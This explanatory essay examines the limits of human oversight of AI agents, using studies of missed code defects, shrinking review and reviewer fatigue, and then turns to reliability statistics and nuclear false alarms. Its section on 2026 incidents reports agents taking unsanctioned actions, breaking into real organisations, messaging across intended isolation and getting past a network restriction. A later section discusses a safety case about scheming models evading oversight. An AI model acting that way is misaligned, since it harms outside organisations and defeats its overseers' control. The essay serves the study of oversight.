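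Many organisations avoid the problem by keeping runs short. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error.

Another option is to check only finished work, but that is also slow. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python wrote short functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers made the agent's code break a requirement but still pass the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

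They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. If ten agents each finished two such tasks an hour, the 20 tasks would take one person 3.6 hours at the slower pace and 1.9 hours at the faster one, so one overseer could not keep up at either pace. Spending more time would not necessarily have exposed more defects, because part of the difference may be the time it took to fix them.

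Participants also seemed to become more careful for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that attention drifts when a machine is working well.

### What happens to review as output grows

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that AI increased output by about 46%, less than the raw doubling, because other things also changed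 in those months.

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. These percentages imply that the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. This suggests that the capacity for careful review barely grew, and that most of the extra changes were approved without comment or handled by software.

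The effect on quality is less clear. The share of changes that developers merged into the company's code fell from 91% to 85%. The share that undid earlier work, which should rise if reviewers let more bad code through, fell slightly. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and outages. Critics of mandatory review could argue that much of the lost review had never caught anything. The figures would be almost the same, though, if the company had let through one rare but disastrous change.

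Evidence from open-source software, where anyone can inspect the code and its reviews, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people formally reviewed about 80% of changes written without AI. For contributors who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, and the rate for these contributors was already about 50% before agents were in use.

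*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most changes made jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing unreviewed. Projects that did merge unreviewed changes skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. These projects seem to reserve review for changes they consider risky. But programmers later use tests to catch errors, so a bad test can hide a fault elsewhere.

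Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This could mean that users are careless or that most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described something similar, though they did little monitoring in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards.

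### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

People could review much less if agents could identify the cases they had probably got wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records. Each system gave an answer and its level of confidence, and answers with confidence below a chosen level went to a person.

Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An organisation that compared only the accuracy scores would not have expected this difference.

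Chatrath and colleagues calculate reliability as:

**reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h**

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. If an organisation accepts 70% of answers and 80% of those are right, people must get at least two thirds of the other cases right to reach 76% overall. The method lets an organisation measure h or assume it, and an assumed value could easily be too high because the doubtful cases may also be the hardest for people. A wrong answer given with high confidence never reaches a reviewer. A target of 76% also leaves nearly a quarter of cases wrong, which would be far too many where one error could be catastrophic.

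### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face so many approval requests that they stop reading them, and they lose practice in the work they are supposed to judge. Developers may then count those approvals as evidence of success, and training on that evidence could favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

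They propose remedies for the companies that build agents and for the organisations that use them.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Fewer, larger decisions | The agent presents a completed unit of work for review all at once |
| Monitoring the review | The organisation plants errors, or checks whether review times fall while approvals stay constant |
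| Training | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and work in shifts |
| Role | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work |

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several remedies, but they have not tested any combination. Recording a view first did not help in the heart-sound study. Separate reviewers and practice without AI take up more of people's time, which is already scarce. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

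One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports neither side strongly. Participants who used agents more often fixed neither more hidden defects than the others, which would suggest they had adapted, nor fewer, which would suggest that use had worn them down. The group was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Participants fixed more defects in the second half of the study (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen how their earlier code performed.

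Another objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that such training often relies on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. They agree that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can eliminate fatigue. Their case is strongest on volume and fatigue. The evidence for lasting damage to skills is weaker, since the colonoscopy studies conflict.

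### The incidents of 2026

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, 10 of 122 runs led to unsanctioned actions online. One result was malicious code, which a human maintainer rejected. The maintainer clearly stopped harm, and was well placed to do so because the project would not have used the code without approval.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that people had configured the tests wrongly and that the problem went back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. At least three months therefore passed between the first of these tests and the disclosure, although the company may have noticed the problem earlier. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

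The largest incident began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One person spending half a minute on each message or file would have needed more than 14 working weeks to read them all.

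The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Both companies later stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got past a network restriction. It then announced a pause on all other tool use by its most capable models.

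These pauses show that people can stop powerful systems even when they lose something by doing so. But the pauses came after agents had crossed the boundaries set for them, when it would have been too late to stop an irreversible action.

People's mistakes allowed some of the harm, and other people limited it. Those who think people cause more failures than they prevent can point to the faulty tests, but replacing the reviewers with software would not have corrected the configuration. Supporters of human control can point to the maintainer and the decisions to pause. Nobody could have followed 1,200 agents closely enough to stop the attack as it developed, so neither view supports relying on people to follow every action. Testing the isolation before the evaluation began would have required far less attention.

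### Whether an agent is like an employee

Companies already supervise thousands of employees without reading everything they do, so they might hope to supervise AI agents the same way. Google DeepMind used this comparison in a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. A model with harmful aims would therefore need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled people, and tests suggested that Gemini was not.

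In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers objected that no case studies or formal analysis supported the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They gave Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as counterexamples. At each company, one faulty change passed through normal controls without anybody trying to hide it. The reviewers concluded that severe harm may require only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks.

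CrowdStrike is the better example, because the reviewers count losses above $1 billion as severe and Knight lost less than half of that. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, while its argument concerned deliberate harm, and that a company would investigate an employee who kept causing such accidents. This reply works for harm that requires many separate acts, but not for harm that a single accepted change can cause, because the investigation would come too late.

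The comparison with employees also fails because of the agents' speed and number. A manager with ten employees rarely faces 300 decisions an hour, and ten employees are less likely than ten copies of one model to make the same mistake.

### Keeping review for actions that can't be undone

If people can't check everything an agent does, they could check only the few actions that would be hard to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is. Organisations could relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable.

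This could work well for the ten agents in the earlier example. If 1% of their combined 300 actions an hour are irreversible, one reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each. But 1,200 agents acting at the same rate would produce 360 irreversible actions an hour, which would take 120 people to review at the same pace. A growing organisation would have to limit how many irreversible actions its agents may attempt, as well as decide who reviews them.

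Somebody also has to identify the irreversible actions in advance, and some are easy to miss. An agent that gets no confirmation of a payment may try again, which looks like a harmless repeat but can send the money twice. In one set of tests that Wang and colleagues cite, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The agent should not decide which actions need approval, because if it wrongly decided that an action didn't, nobody would review that action.

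*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a checkpoint is no real control if the reviewer sees the wrong evidence or reviews the action after it has taken effect. The reviewer needs the power to stop the action and an independent basis for judging it, such as the original records instead of the agent's summary. In practice, a separate program has to hold the action until the reviewer explicitly approves it.

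Even then, most requests that reach the reviewer will probably be sound, so the reviewer faces the same problem as a radiologist looking for rare cancers. Before an organisation relaxes its approval rules, it could plant some bad requests to check that the reviewer still notices them.

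## What a record without catastrophe can prove

Both sides of the argument about oversight cite records without catastrophe that are too short to rule out an unacceptable risk. Supporters of human control point out that no false alarm has started a nuclear war while people made the final decision, and supporters of automation point to machines that have run for years without a fatal failure. An organisation whose agents have never caused a disaster may reason the same way and see no need to plant bad requests.

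### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a safeguard fails with the same probability p each time somebody needs it, and the occasions are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

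| Occasions without a failure | Upper limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If officers have dismissed five serious false alarms, the chance that they would get the next one wrong could still be as high as 45%. That is the upper limit the record allows, and the best guess is lower. Someone who initially treated every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of false alarms dismissed, or one in seven.

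The result also depends on which alarms are counted. None of the calls that Hart and Goldwater counted led to a launch, so the 95% upper limit on the chance that a call leads to a launch is 0.08% for the 3,703 routine calls, 2% for the 147 about possible threats, and 53% for the four threat assessment conferences. Counting the routine calls makes the officers look very reliable, but in most of those calls nobody came near a decision to launch.

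As far as outsiders know, no government has let software decide alone whether to launch, so there have been no trials and the upper limit on its failure rate is 100%. This doesn't mean that software would be worse than the officers, because the limit falls as trials without a failure accumulate. Comparing two limits can therefore reveal more about how often each safeguard has been tested than about how well it works.

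Multiplying upper limits is also misleading. Suppose three independent safeguards have each worked ten times out of ten. The upper limit on each one's chance of failure is 26%, and the product of the three is 1.7%. Multiplying the best guesses, which are one in twelve each, gives 0.06%, about thirty times less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about a risk instead of a deliberately cautious figure. But very little is known about how a president would respond to a false warning.

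### Testing software that should almost never fail

Aviation has a well-known target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even if the target were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked whether anyone could show that a piece of software met the target.

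They considered the best possible test result, a long run with no failures at all. If failures arrive at a constant rate and the tester starts with no idea what that rate is, the chance of running for another t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 99% chance of surviving another ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another thousand. A tester must see a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years, before giving the software a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

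Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long, on average, a test would run before a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission failed once.

| Copies on test | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
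| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because testing first exposes the faults that cause failures most often. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

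An engineer can add other evidence, such as the developer's past successes. But even if ten earlier products from the same developer all met the target, the formula for clean records gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one will miss it. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence helps, but not nearly enough. After a thousand hours of testing, an engineer can believe the system will run for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed it before the test.

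The limit Butler and Finelli describe varies with the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, although not practical in every case. A system that makes few decisions is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Software that judged only serious missile alarms might receive inputs that rarely. But somebody would have to invent millions of alarms to test it, and the result would depend on how closely those resembled real ones. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes the same point about simulation, that faster computers allow much longer tests and the main doubt becomes whether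 the test itself is sound.

Low error rates are just as hard to prove for people. To show that an officer misjudges fewer than 1 alarm in 10,000, a trainer would need about 30,000 drill alarms without a mistake, which would take 82 years at one drill a day. A hundred officers could complete that many in ten months, but the result would apply only to their average error rate. Likewise, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than American drivers do.

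Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safeguards. It would make sense to assume a minimum failure rate for human checks too, and to add separate safeguards.

### Two readings of a near miss

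In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and two nuclear bombs fell from it. On one of them, three of the four safety mechanisms no longer prevented an explosion, and only a single switch did. People can agree on these facts and still expect different things from the next crash. An optimist can say that the design worked, because it included four mechanisms in case some failed, while a pessimist can say that one switch saved part of the state.

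A simple product separates what a near miss reveals from what it leaves open:

**catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that the remaining safeguards fail**

Frequent near misses give a good estimate of how many happen per year but can leave the chance that one becomes a catastrophe almost unknown. Suppose two warning centres each have one false alarm a year that gets past the software. At the first, the duty officer is the only remaining safeguard against a launch. The second has a duty officer, an independent sensor and a rule that the government waits for an explosion. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently, the first centre will cause a war about once in ten years and the second about once in a thousand. Yet even the first has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a war.

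To choose between the readings, an investigator needs to know how many safeguards were left, whether one cause could have defeated them all, and whether what stopped the accident will be there next time. A rule that officers must compare two sensors will be, but Petrov might not, since he was on duty because a colleague was ill. Tests can show how often the remaining safeguard fails and in what conditions.

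After an accident, investigators nearly always find earlier events that, in hindsight, look like warnings. These events are useful predictors only if they were more common at places that had accidents than at places that didn't, and few people count them at places where nothing went wrong.

People also have to hear about a near miss to learn from it. In December 1974 an airliner crashed on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the pilots misunderstood an ambiguous response from a controller. All 92 people on board died. Another airline had warned its pilots after a similar near miss, but had not told other airlines. Since 1976 an American system has collected confidential reports of such events from pilots and controllers. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more people are willing to admit mistakes.

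### Records that are secret, or that nobody survives to keep

Outsiders can't do this kind of analysis for nuclear warnings. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Even less data is available for Soviet and Russian forces.

Alarms missing from the historical record don't necessarily make it look better than it was. Suppose historians know of five serious alarms, but there were really twenty, and officers dismissed them all. The upper limit on the chance of failure per alarm drops from 45% to 14%, so the officers look more reliable, but alarms turn out to be four times as common. The upper limit on the chance of war in a given year hardly changes, because the number of years and the number of wars are the same.

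Some catastrophes could leave nobody to record them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this problem arose with particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and that the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still there. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival proves little by itself, because anybody able to consider the question must live on a planet that survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

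If one world had no risk of human extinction and another had a 5% risk each year, the second would have only about a 15% chance of lasting 37 years. A visitor who found one of them intact after that time, without knowing which it was, would have good reason to think it was the safe one. But inhabitants can only observe a world that has survived, so philosophers dispute how much evidence they can draw from its survival. The problem is less severe for nuclear war than for extinction, because a war that killed nine people in ten would still leave hundreds of millions to remember it.

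### A model of war by mistake

In a 2013 preprint, Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the risk of an American or Russian launch in response to a false warning. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The model adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplies them when all are necessary.

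In calm periods, a false alarm has to pass three stages. Separate types of sensor must appear to confirm an attack, officers must promote the alarm to a conference that includes the president, and the president must decide to launch before the apparent missiles arrive. In a crisis, an alarm from one type of sensor may be enough if nobody resolves it in time. The main inputs, apart from a small contribution from nuclear terrorism, are these:

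| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Minor alarms a year in each country | 43 to 255 | American data, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms a year in each country | None or two | American data, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve a minor alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
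| Chance that a leader launches in a calm period | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

In the model, the chance that a minor alarm is still unresolved when the leader has to decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average resolution time, both in minutes. If the average resolution time is 3.5 minutes, about 1% of alarms remain unresolved after 16 minutes and 75% after one minute. The leader has practically no time to decide in the model if the missile comes from a submarine near the Russian coast.

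The median estimate is a 0.9% chance of such a war each year, and the mean is about 2%. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. Over fifty years, the low end implies a 1% chance of war and the high end a 97% chance. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in a calm period, the median falls to 0.3%.

Barrett and colleagues find that this range depends on several important inputs, including the decision time, the number of serious alarms, whether the apparent missiles come from land or from submarines, and the chance that a leader launches. The last input represents the human safeguard, and the model's estimate of it rests on almost no evidence. Because every path to war in the model requires a leader to launch, the estimated risk would fall by a factor of about 30 to 50 if leaders launched in one case in a hundred instead of a third or half of cases.

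The calm-period figure depends on little except the lack of a war, as a rough calculation shows. In the model, the two countries together have about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or 63 in the 37 years it covers. If none of them reached a president, the chance that the next one does is about 1 in 65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the one-in-three chance of a launch gives 0.9% a year. With half as many alarms the answer is still about 0.8%, because officers would also have had fewer chances to show that they could stop one. Barrett and colleagues report a weaker form of this effect in the full model.

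The one-in-three figure comes from counting the 1995 rocket as a case in which a leader considered launching and did not. Podvig doubts that the alarm got that far. If he is right, there are no cases, and the same method raises the average to one in two. Removing a disputed near miss would make leaders look more dangerous in this part of the model, although nothing about them had changed.

Barrett and colleagues also compare their estimates with history. Thirty-seven years without such a war put the upper limit on the annual risk at 8%, and their estimates fall below it. This is a weak test because 37 years without such a war would be about 47% likely if the annual risk were 2%, and 99% likely if it were 0.02%.

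The model is more useful for comparing precautions, since many of its doubtful inputs affect each option alike. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each country took its forces off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk would fall to 0.5%. In the model, moving the submarines reduces risk because it gives people more time to recognise a false alarm.

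### When the calculation is less certain than its answer

A safety engineer may reply that a good analysis can establish a tiny risk without waiting for history. Ord and colleagues point out that any such analysis gives the probability of catastrophe only if its own reasoning is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

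Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One safety analysis for an American particle accelerator used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The accelerator had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap in the argument about survival.

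An estimated risk of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall, even though errors in an analysis can make a risk look too high as well as too low. Ord and colleagues also reject the objection that their argument would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so they say the two risks cancel out. They also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. Even if that chance were 90%, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

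Their formula is very hard to apply because it requires the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis is wrong, which hardly anybody knows. The formula also matters much less when the calculated risk is large. If Barrett's reasoning is wrong, for example, the actual risk could be higher or lower than the calculated 1% a year.

Suppose a manufacturer calculates that its machine will have one fatal failure per billion hours. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis missed something that raises the true rate to one per 10,000 hours, the expected rate is about one per ten million hours, a hundred times the manufacturer's figure. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX made this kind of mistake by assuming that pilots would respond immediately.

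A calculation about human oversight can be further off. If three reviewers each miss 1 error in 1,000, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error one time in a billion. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that all three rely on the same faulty screen and together miss half the errors, the chance of a miss becomes 1 in 2,000, which is 500,000 times the calculated figure. Brown's proposed assurance in 1980 that human safeguards would catch every false alert implied a calculated risk of zero, and the formula applies there too.

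An independent second argument helps in both cases. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of the risk that accelerators might create black holes, because it gave three separate reasons to think them harmless, each needed only if the previous ones failed. They also recommend that one team assess a risk while another tries to show the danger is real.

### Evidence that doesn't require a disaster

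Small tests can't show that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion, but most decisions about oversight don't require that. Twenty planted errors are nearly always enough to tell an overseer who catches 95% of errors from one who catches half. If an organisation sends 300 planted errors through its whole chain of checks and none gets through, the chance that the chain misses an error of that kind is probably below 1%. Testing the whole chain also captures the effect of any dependence between the checks, which testing them separately would miss.

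Simulators allow a direct comparison of officers and software, which history can't provide. A warning centre could replay the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 to both, mixed with simulated attacks. It could vary the number of missiles, the time available and the state of relations with the other country, and record how often each dismissed a simulated attack and how often each believed a false alarm. The results would be more reliable for peacetime than for a crisis.

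Counting interventions is easy, but the count can easily mislead. Suppose two reviewers each overrule a system 50 times in 10,000 cases. One is right 45 times and misses 5 errors, and the other is right 10 times and misses 40. An organisation can see the difference only if it checks the interventions and re-examines some of the cases the reviewers accepted. If a careful recheck of 1,000 randomly chosen accepted cases found 4 errors, the organisation could estimate that there were about 40 among all 9,950 accepted cases.

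Two reviewers can also help estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same, then the second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all errors, there were 60, and the two together found 50 and missed 10. The true total is probably higher, because errors that are easy for one person to see tend to be easy for the other.

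Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an analysis of a rare disaster correctly predicts smaller, more common events. Barrett's model uses an assumption about how quickly officers resolve minor alarms, which NORAD could check against its records. Publishing the recorded times would replace one of the model's assumptions with a measurement, but it would not show what a president would do with an unresolved alarm.
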